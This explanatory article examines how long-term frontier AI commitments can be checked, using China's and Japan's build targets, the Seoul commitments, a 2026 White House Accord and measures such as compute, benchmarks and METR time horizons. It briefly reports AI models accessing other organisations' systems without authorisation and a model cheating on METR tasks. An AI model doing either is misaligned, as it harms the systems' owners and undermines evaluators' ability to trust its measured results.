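# How to verify long-term commitments on frontier AI development

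## What long-term AI commitments are and who has made them

A long-term commitment on frontier AI is a public promise by a state or company about the development of advanced artificial intelligence, due years or decades after it is made. A government may promise that its AI industry will reach a certain size by 2030. A company may promise to test its models before releasing them, or not to build a model it cannot make safe. Only some of these commitments are legally binding.

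"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents), which sixteen companies agreed to, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore be frontier AI one year and not the next, even if the model itself has not changed.

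A model's scale is usually measured by the computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, in FLOP, above which a duty or a ban applies. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations per second, which is the unit for commitments about how much hardware to install rather than how large a model can be. China Daily (2026) reported that China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity for 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1,590 quintillion operations per second. In theory, that capacity could complete a large training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten and a half minutes, but nobody runs a whole country's chips as one machine.

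Monitoring, verification and enforcement are also distinct. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release. Monitoring is the regular collection of information. For example, a public office could ask the company each quarter which models it released and which of those the laboratory tested, and publish the answers. If the office then compares the release dates with the laboratory's own dated records, that is verification, because the company does not fully control those records. If a regulator fines the company for releasing an untested model, that is enforcement. An office can monitor a promise without verifying that it was kept, and it can prove a breach that nobody has the power to punish.

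### Three kinds of commitment

A build target is a commitment to reach a level of investment, capacity, capability or use by a certain date. In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target for the size of the country's AI industry in 2030, in a plan available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI aims for at least 20 billion euros in combined investment a year by 2030, according to the OECD's *Tracking Europe’s progress on AI*. Japan's Moonshot programme has the longest horizon, funding research towards goals for 2050 under the Cabinet Office's *Guidelines for Operation and Evaluation of the Moonshot R&D Program* (2020).

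A conduct commitment is a promise to follow a practice, such as testing or auditing, while developing AI. Most of the Seoul text consists of conduct commitments. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed, also consists of them.

A restraint commitment is a promise not to train, build or deploy beyond a stated limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under their draft treaty, the United States, China and their partners would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans, potentially for decades.

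One document can contain more than one kind of commitment. The Seoul text mainly lists practices, but the companies also promise in it not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

| Party | Promise | Date due | Legal force | Who checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build targets** | | | | | |
| China (2017 plan) | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan; world's primary AI innovation centre | 2030, with steps in 2020 and 2025 | State Council plan, open to adjustment | Yearly and mid-term assessments; assessor not named | DigiChina |
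| EU and member states (Coordinated Plan) | At least €20 billion a year in combined AI investment | 2030 | Shared policy plan | The OECD has reviewed progress, with Commission funding | OECD |
| Japan (Moonshot Goal 3) | AI robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people | 2050, with targets for 2030 | Government research programme; a state council may change the goal or end the programme | Outside experts in a review system that the funding agency sets up | Cabinet Office |
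| **Conduct commitment** | | | | | |
| Sixteen AI companies (Seoul, 2024) | Publish a safety framework; assess severe risks and keep them within limits | Framework by the AI summit in France (February 2025); the rest open-ended | Voluntary | Nobody named | AGORA |
| **Restraint commitment** | | | | | |
| Coalition led by the US and China (**proposal only**) | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | From entry into force, potentially for decades | None | A technical body of the coalition, and the states' own intelligence work | Scher and colleagues |

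Very few commitments now in force run for decades. The table has only one, Japan's, and a strict reader could exclude it because its goal concerns robots rather than frontier general-purpose models. China's plan spans thirteen years, the EU's spans twelve from its launch in 2018, and the only dated promise in the Seoul text fell due within a year. The MIRI draft would run longest if the halt lasted, but it binds nobody, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Still, the Chinese and Japanese build targets have produced years of evidence about how such promises hold up over time.

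### China's 2017 plan

Under the State Council's three-step plan, China's core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries at 1, 5 and 10 trillion. The plan also has aims with no measure attached, above all that China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It places an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and calls for annual and mid-term assessments and "dynamic adjustment" as the technology develops, but does not specify who should carry out the assessments. A three-year action plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018) added some concrete metrics for the period to 2020.

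According to official figures, China passed the trillion-yuan mark five years early. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). EHangzhou's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) reports that the 2024 figure was above 900 billion, up 24 percent from the year before. That growth rate implies roughly 725 billion in 2023, so China had passed its 2025 target at least two years early.

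The estimates come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025) describes as an institute under Li's own ministry, so the ministry that promotes the industry also measures it. The passage of the 2017 plan that sets the figures does not define which firms or sales belong to the "core". The target may have been passed so early because the industry boomed, because the drafters aimed low, or because more firms or sales came to be counted as core, and the published totals do not show which. A trillion yuan of sales would also not make China the world's primary innovation centre, which is the part of the promise that other governments care about.

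The larger target is not yet due. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that Zheng Shanjie, who heads the state planning commission, said in March 2026 that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030. The State Council chose the same figure nine years earlier.

### Japan's Moonshot programme

Japan's programme has ten goals, nine for 2050 and one, on health, for 2040. Its guidelines allow support for at most ten years from the start of research. Outside experts review the work in the third and fifth years and, if it continues, in the eighth and tenth. The funding agency evaluates itself in the other years. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the government body that sets the goals, decides in the fifth year whether the programme continues.

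Research on Goal 3, which covers AI robots, began at the end of 2020, so the last scheduled review falls in 2030, twenty years before the goal is due. After that, the guidelines provide only for a follow-up evaluation once "a certain period of time" has passed, and they do not assign anyone to check whether the goal has been met in 2050. That leaves the interim targets for a monitor to track, and CSTI has already replaced those.

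The official English text, the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*, pairs each of its three aims for 2050 with a target for 2030. By 2030 Japan was to have robots with which more than 90 percent of people feel comfortable under certain conditions, a robot system that helps to discover scientific principles for specific problems, and robots that work unattended, under human supervision, in specific circumstances. The five-year review, CSTI's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標３）* (2025), found steady progress on all three strands, but it deleted the 2030 targets and kept the aims for 2050. It says circumstances had changed greatly since the government set the goal, as companies and laboratories, mainly in the United States and China, had begun to connect generative AI to humanoid robots and try them out in factories and warehouses. CSTI adopted the review on 28 November 2025.

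Two new targets replaced the old ones. Kuniyoshi's *Moonshot Goal3 PD’s policy* gives their English wording from the draft stage. By 2030, Japan is to have a prototype of a general-purpose humanoid robot that completes a series of tasks in specific locations with human assistance and is "suitable for private investment", and is to have laid the foundations for a robot that can adapt to any situation. Neither target sets a numerical threshold, whereas a survey could have measured progress towards the old 90 percent figure, although the meaning of "comfortable" was vague.

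CSTI saw the gap and let the programme continue only if it set technical levels for its eighth and tenth years. Kuniyoshi Yasuo, the Tokyo roboticist who became programme director in December 2025, supplied them in July 2026. In *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (Kuniyoshi, 2026), he undertakes to show by 2028 at least one kind of task that earlier robots could not do. By 2030 the prototype is to manage two or more kinds of real work even when objects are missing or out of place. An observer could check these levels at a demonstration, but the commitment is weaker because the call for projects let applicants choose their own tasks, so long as these were useful and hard.

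CSTI reviewed Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the same day and continued all four with changed targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について（目標１・２・３・６）* (2026). The revision broke no rule, since the guidelines let the council change even the goals themselves when society or technology changes. But anyone who checks Japan's progress in 2030 has to know which version of the targets applies, and in June 2026 the Cabinet Office's English page on Goal 3 still showed the targets that the council had deleted seven months earlier.

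### What a long horizon adds

Any promise can be vague or hard to check, but one that spans ten or thirty years has three further difficulties. The Japanese and Chinese cases show two of them.

The politicians who make long-term commitments often leave office well before the deadline. Shinzo Abe was prime minister when Japan's government announced its first six Moonshot goals, according to Research Professional News' *Prime minister Shinzo Abe lays out targets including quantum computing and robotics*. Three others held the post between him and Sanae Takaichi, whose cabinet has its own AI-robot target, a market of 20 trillion yen by 2040, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026). The newer target does not cancel the older one, but it gives ministers a nearer goal of their own to be judged by. Researchers also age, and CSTI asked the Goal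 3 teams to hand over to a younger generation by the eighth-year review at the latest. Kuniyoshi reports that more than half of the new project managers are in their forties or younger, so that they will still be at work in 2050. Some may not be, since a manager who is 45 in 2026 will be 69 by then. In 2050 there will probably be nobody in post who can explain what the goal's drafters meant, so a checker will have to rely on what they wrote down.

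Meanwhile, the meaning of a commitment's words changes as the technology does. China's planners wrote in 2017 of "swarm intelligence" and "cross-medium intelligence". DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the country's plan for 2026–30 is its first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular. The "AI industry" that officials count today thus includes products that the drafters of the target had never seen. Exact numbers have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what a model can do for a given amount of training computation, so a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow stronger models each year. If the wording moves with the technology, older models are no longer covered. A promise to test "frontier" models, for example, stops applying to last year's model once better ones appear, even if last year's model is still dangerous.

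The cost of keeping the promise also tends to come before the benefit. For Goal 3, the budget ceilings in Kuniyoshi's call for projects total 13.7 billion yen for the fourteen projects selected. Nearly all of that is due to be spent by 2030, while Japan expects the robots in 2050. Still, a build target usually produces prototypes, jobs or sales along the way, and China's government could announce a bigger industry every year.

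A commitment to restraint has no such instalments. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would prevent some useful AI from being built, give up the American lead in the field, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. These drawbacks would begin when the treaty took effect. The benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, which no government can point to on a given day. A party therefore has reason to break its promise from the first year, and checking only at the due date would be too late.

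## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

If a company promises to develop AI responsibly until 2046, nobody can show in 2031 that it has broken its word, because the promise is too vague to check. Yearly checks need specific claims, derived from the promise, that can be shown to be true or false by a stated date using named evidence.

The company in the earlier example promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release. Before anyone can check this promise, somebody has to write down eight things.

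1. The responsible party. This should be a company or public office that will answer for the result, rather than "the industry". If several parties share a promise, the text should give each one's part.
2. The act or quantity. "Test every new model" stays unclear until the drafters decide whether an update to an old model counts as new, and how much testing counts as a test.
3. The baseline. If the laboratory already tested nine of the company's last ten models, the promise adds very little.
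4. The final date, when the promise ends or falls due.
5. The interim dates. In a 20-year promise these matter more than the final date.
6. The evidence. Here it would be the company's release dates and the laboratory's own dated reports.
7. Who may see the evidence. Reports on dangerous capabilities may have to stay secret, in which case the text should name somebody outside the company who can read them and confirm publicly that they exist.
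8. What would count as failure. The laboratory might finish a day late, miss one model in twenty or lose a report. The company will dispute each of these cases unless the text settles them beforehand.

A monitor checking an existing promise will usually find some of these missing. The monitor can either ask the party that made the promise for the missing details and publish the answer, or make an assumption and label it as one. A monitor who fills the gaps without saying so will end up judging a different promise from the one the party made.

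### A number that is hard to check

A promise with a number and a date may still need work before anyone can check it. The EU's target is 20 billion euros in combined AI investment a year by 2030, but the OECD found that fewer than half of the 27 member states have dedicated AI budgets. In the other states, of which there are at least fourteen, any AI spending sits inside budgets for research, health, defence and so on, so somebody has to estimate it.

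Those estimates could determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the fourteen governments could justify any figure between 100 million and 400 million euros, depending on whether it counts the whole cost of a hospital scanner that runs AI software or only the software. Their joint total could then be anywhere between 1.4 billion and 5.6 billion euros. The difference of 4.2 billion, about a fifth of the EU's target, would come entirely from how the governments count.

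The word "combined" also makes it unclear who is responsible for a shortfall. If the total for 2030 came to 17 billion, every government could blame the others, unless each had promised a share. The date is ambiguous too, since "a year by 2030" could mean that investment must reach 20 billion once, in 2030, or that it must stay at that level afterwards.

Governments could fix much of this early with a more modest claim, that every member state will publish its AI spending for the previous year by 30 June, using a common list of budget lines. It would be clear whether each government had done so. After a few years the totals would be comparable, and the 20 billion would have a definite meaning.

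### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence specifies no quantities. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It is 308 words long and sets no deadlines, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post.

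Under the accord, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. An outsider could check some of these far more easily than others.

The innermost layer consists of "robust internal controls", which monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord sets no standard for "robust", so nobody can test whether the controls meet it. But the controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and a failure of that kind can be observed. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. After another such case, critics could reasonably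 say that the company responsible had broken its promise. The company could reply that it had promised controls rather than perfection, and outsiders may hear of a case only if the company or its victim discloses it.

An internal team should then make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. A company could publish the team's size and the name of its head. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether the company has "empowered" the team, because the people who know best work at the company.

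Each company should partner "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The National Law Review notes that the text does not specify the auditor's qualifications, a standard of independence, test methods, or any duty to report or publish the results. A company could permanently satisfy this wording with a single short review by a consultant it chose and paid.

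Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover. This layer is the easiest to check, at least in part, because the company could show that the committee exists by publishing the board's resolution naming it. But the accord has no rule on what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

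There is also no baseline. AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers before signing. If so, the companies can keep their promise without changing anything. If the claim is wrong about one of them, a monitor will struggle to show what that company has improved since signing. A description of each company's controls as of 29 September 2026 would help in both cases.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), an earlier set of voluntary commitments, was clearer about scope and duration. Its promises about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A monitor can therefore work out roughly which models are covered and what would end the commitments.

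### "Believe", "should" and "will"

Much of the dispute about the accord concerns its verbs. Connor Martin criticises them in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). He used to work at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that can impose conditions on foreign investments to protect national security. The accord introduces its four layers with a sentence that begins "we believe each company should implement". Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. He finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

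Martin is right that a company could "believe" it should hire an auditor and never hire one. But the companies did promise more than meetings. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), which quotes most of the accord, reports that the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

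Even with better verbs, the accord would not have been checkable, because its other terms are too vague. If a company "will implement robust internal controls", an outsider cannot test whether they are "robust". One meeting every ten years would satisfy "will meet regularly".

The legal test Martin takes from CFIUS is more useful than his point about verbs. He writes that the law requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

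An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the danger. The accord might meet this test, since Martin sees promising ideas in it, though he objects that it does not change the companies' commercial incentives. It is hard to verify, because no company has to show its audit reports to anyone outside, and hard to monitor, because it sets no dates. The government did set deadlines for itself, but they do not bind the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government is to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new Super Intelligence Force is to describe AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. For enforcement, the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency.

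Martin's test covers whether keeping a commitment would do any good. The eight-point procedure does not, so whoever drafts a commitment has to consider that separately. For example, a company could promise to publish a two-page safety report every 1 March until 2046. Anyone could check whether it did, but the reports might make nobody safer.

The comparison with CFIUS is also a little unfair to the accord. Investors accept the committee's conditions because it has legal power over their investments, whereas the six companies signed voluntarily, so the White House had less to bargain with.

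### The case for flexible wording

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord's looseness as a strength because companies and government can adapt as AI capabilities change. It also argues that the accord avoids the usual faults of licensing, because each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. After an accident, the audits could help courts distinguish recklessness from a risk that accepted practice overlooked. The National Law Review likewise suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. This is a serious argument for a promise meant to last 20 years, since AI test methods fixed in 2006 would be of little use to an auditor today.

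Cato also argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its voluntary promise, because the companies made their promises in public. The FTC enforces US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business conduct. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the commission still pursues companies over allegedly false statements about what their AI products can do, although it has cut back on cases about the capabilities themselves. The FTC can also obtain evidence that a journalist cannot. It is investigating several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

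Cato's two arguments are in tension, however. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement was false or misleading, which is harder when the statement is vague. The commission could probably act against a company that claimed to have an external auditor and had none. It would have much more trouble acting against a company whose controls were merely poor. Cato asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what sanctions the government could impose. It fears that the lack of clear limits invites abuse by the executive. These doubts resemble Martin's complaint, although Cato thinks much better of the accord as a whole.

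The FTC's support for a 20-year promise may also not last the full term. In 2024 the commission imposed a consent order on Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write product reviews, on the theory that businesses might pass them off as genuine. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who dissented, later became chair. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, after the White House had told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the FTC rarely sets aside an order unless the company asks. Someone other than the FTC should therefore also be able to establish a breach, using evidence that the commitment itself requires.

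### The audit sentence rewritten for 20 years

Martin and Cato could each get much of what they want from a text that fixes who does what by when but leaves the test methods open. The accord's sentence on external audits is a good place to try this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers audits that a company organises for itself, but external audits involve the same design choices: what the audit covers, who carries it out, how often, and what sensitive information the auditors may see. The accord gives a rough scope and requires an outside auditor, but leaves frequency and access open.

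The following version is an illustration, and no company has agreed to it.

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2046, the company, and any company that takes over its frontier models, will have an independent auditor assess every year whether its controls on those models work as intended. The auditor may not own shares in the company or earn more than 5 percent of its income from the company. The auditor chooses the test methods. The assessment covers the company's most capable model, released or not, and every other model on a list that the auditor approves each January. By 31 January 2027, the company will give a named public office a description of the controls it was using on 1 January.

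Four claims then fall due every year.

| Due | Claim (illustration) | Evidence | Who may see it | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The company has named its auditor and listed the models that the audit covers | Dated notice on the company's website, with the auditor's approval | Everyone | No notice, or a list without the auditor's approval |
| 30 June | The auditor has received every record it asked for | Signed statement by the auditor | Everyone sees the statement; only the auditor sees the records | The auditor reports a refusal or issues no statement |
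| 31 October | The auditor has reported on the controls for every listed model | Full report, and a summary that marks each control as working, failing or untestable | The board committee and the public office see the report; everyone sees the summary | No report or summary, or a listed model missing from either |
| 31 December | The company has answered every failing in the report | Published reply with a repair date for each failing | Everyone | No reply, or a failing without a repair date |

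This comes to 80 claims per company over the 20 years, or 480 if all six signatories took part. A member of the public could check most of them by opening a web page and noting the date. For the June claim, the public would have to take the auditor's word, so its reliability depends on how auditors work inside a company, which a later section covers.

If a company's controls fail badly and its auditor publishes that on time, the company has still kept this promise. The accord's sentence is about having an assessment, and if every bad result counted as a breach, companies would have a strong reason to hire a lenient auditor. Under the December claim, the company at least has to say when it will repair each failing. A stricter draft would also require a check, a year later, that it had done so.

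Some of the wording is there because the promise is meant to last 20 years. The auditor approves a new list of models each January because a fixed compute threshold would go out of date. The promise passes to any company that takes over the models, since a sale could otherwise end it. The draft still has no provision for the closure of the public office, which is a real possibility over that period.

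### What precision costs

A text like this would probably attract fewer signatures than the loose accord, which got only six. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting and did not sign. They may have had reasons unrelated to the wording, or nobody may have asked them. But a company's lawyers would notice that the FTC could later call any dated claim false. Companies will be less willing to sign anything precise the better Cato's enforcement argument works. Detail does not put every company off, since the 2023 commitments were more detailed than the accord, as Martin points out, and companies still made them.

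Precise commitments also burden small developers more than large ones. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, the signatories would already have the staff and committees it calls for, while smaller competitors would have to pay to set them up. Cato also worries that smaller companies have no say in rules that may eventually govern them. A yearly audit with four deadlines would add to their costs. A drafter might therefore give them longer intervals, but that would weaken the checks on a small company that suddenly builds a very capable model.

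A company might also keep only to the letter of its promise. In the illustration above, it could release its strongest model in November, just after the October report, and the auditor would not have to report on it until the following October. A further claim, tied to each release, would close that gap, but a company that wanted to evade the audit would look for another. It therefore makes sense to keep the accord's broad sentence above the claims, as a statement of their purpose. A monitor could then report that a company had met all four claims in 2031 but had still left its strongest model unaudited for most of the year.

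## Choosing measures that stay valid as AI changes

The rewritten audit promise avoids numbers by letting the auditor approve the list of models and choose the tests. But a promise to reach or stay below a certain level needs a measure, and what that measure means may change within ten years even if its definition stays the same. Commitments on frontier AI mostly rely on training computation, benchmark scores, the length of task a model can complete, or money and hardware capacity, each of which becomes unreliable in a different way.

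### Training computation

Developers can estimate a model's training computation before a run begins, and large runs need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count. But training computation measures only the model's scale, not its abilities, and better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed for the same result.

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. If the factor is 3, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take a third of that next year. Over five years the factor compounds to 3⁵, or 243, so an unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow results that take 2.43 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the yearly factor is 6, the five-year factor is 7,776.

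The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The higher figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Two informal estimates are higher still. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, the guess is 10× a year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the forecast for the following year is about 20×, despite the figure in the title.

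| Estimate | Factor per year | Range | Five-year factor | Range over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 243 | 20 to 4,100 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1 to 50 | 7,776 | 1 to 312 million |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100,000 | 32 to 312 million |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 3.2 million | 32 to 320 billion |

The five-year columns are simple arithmetic that assumes a constant rate, which none of the sources predicts. Still, with ranges this wide, nobody can know today what limit will be right in 2031.

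The ranges are wide partly because companies often do not disclose how much computation they used, and partly because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's estimate is of the catch-up rate, which is how fast the least computation anyone has used to match an existing level of capability is falling. Part of that fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Distillation can bring a small run close to an existing model, but it does not produce capabilities that no model has yet. The catch-up rate is therefore right for a limit meant to keep known dangers out of reach, but probably too high for a limit meant to prevent new ones.

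A monitor can see the drift by comparing models of different ages that took the same amount of computation to train. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that does much better on a general knowledge test than GPT-3, from 2020. A monitor could repeat the comparison every year with the best model trained below the limit.

Counting FLOP can also miss a change in the pace of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

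A treaty could try to slow the drift by restricting research. The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit computation and also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The ban might work, because all the estimates above come from years when companies were free to look for better methods and spent heavily on the search.

A cap on training compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the run. For small models that take about 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, all the improvements it tested together made training only about 8 times more efficient. Epoch AI notes that extending the paper's trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If the largest gains appear only in ever larger runs, a cap would prevent some of them. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the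 larger figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, in which case a ban on algorithm research alone would leave much of it unchecked. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects both better algorithms and better data to keep improving AI under a cap.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Unlike training computation, a benchmark directly measures what a model can do, at least on those problems. But scores can't go above 100 percent, so a benchmark can't measure how much models improve after they reach that limit.

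FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed useful as a measure for about 14 months. The best model scored about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. Even so, a government that had promised in 2025 to reach 90 percent by 2030 would have met its target more than three years early without doing anything.

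A conduct commitment can lose its usefulness in the same way. Suppose a company promises to run a particular test for dangerous knowledge before every release, and to add safeguards if a model scores above 80 percent. Once every new model scores 99 percent, the company can still keep its promise, but the test no longer distinguishes a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains why a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models well before scores reach 100 percent. Models solve the easy problems first, and a problem that every model solves no longer helps to compare them. If all the leading models solve the same 95 problems out of 100, any ranking depends on the other five, and if the answer key is wrong for three of those, only two problems remain for a valid comparison.

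OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, in February 2026, partly because some of its problems were faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still score only 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score could partly reflect memory.

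Keeping a benchmark's problems secret prevents memorisation, but apparently not saturation, the point at which the best models score too high to be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did not last longer than those with closed questions either. A monitor should therefore expect any benchmark to saturate during a ten-year promise, and should look for a replacement once the leading models' scores cluster near the maximum.

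### Length of task

The time horizon is METR's attempt to measure AI capability on a scale with no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) has had to correct the misreading that a 12-hour horizon means the model can work alone for 12 hours.

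METR gives each model many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A scale based on task length in hours can reliably measure AI ability only as far as the available tasks allow. In March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the length of the rest. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

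Near that edge, the curve depends heavily on tasks that should hardly matter. METR demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. The scoring rules matter even more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

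The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A promise to slow down if the horizon doubles within six months would be triggered by different amounts of progress depending on where the horizon started.

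Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. This counts against using the horizon to forecast what AI will do in the workplace. It is less damaging to a commitment that only limits the horizon measured on METR's test, though such a limit would be a rough guide to real danger.

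In November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such tasks will probably remain valid measures for longer. But people have to judge the results, and judges in 2036 may have different standards from judges in 2026.

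METR publishes a margin of error for this measure, and a wide margin is the clearest warning sign that the estimate is unreliable. If the upper end of the range is several times the central estimate, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, a monitor should not declare a breach based on the central estimate alone.

### Money and capacity

Spending and hardware capacity measure what a country or company puts into AI. Neither measure has an upper limit, and many build targets are promises to spend a certain amount or install a certain capacity.

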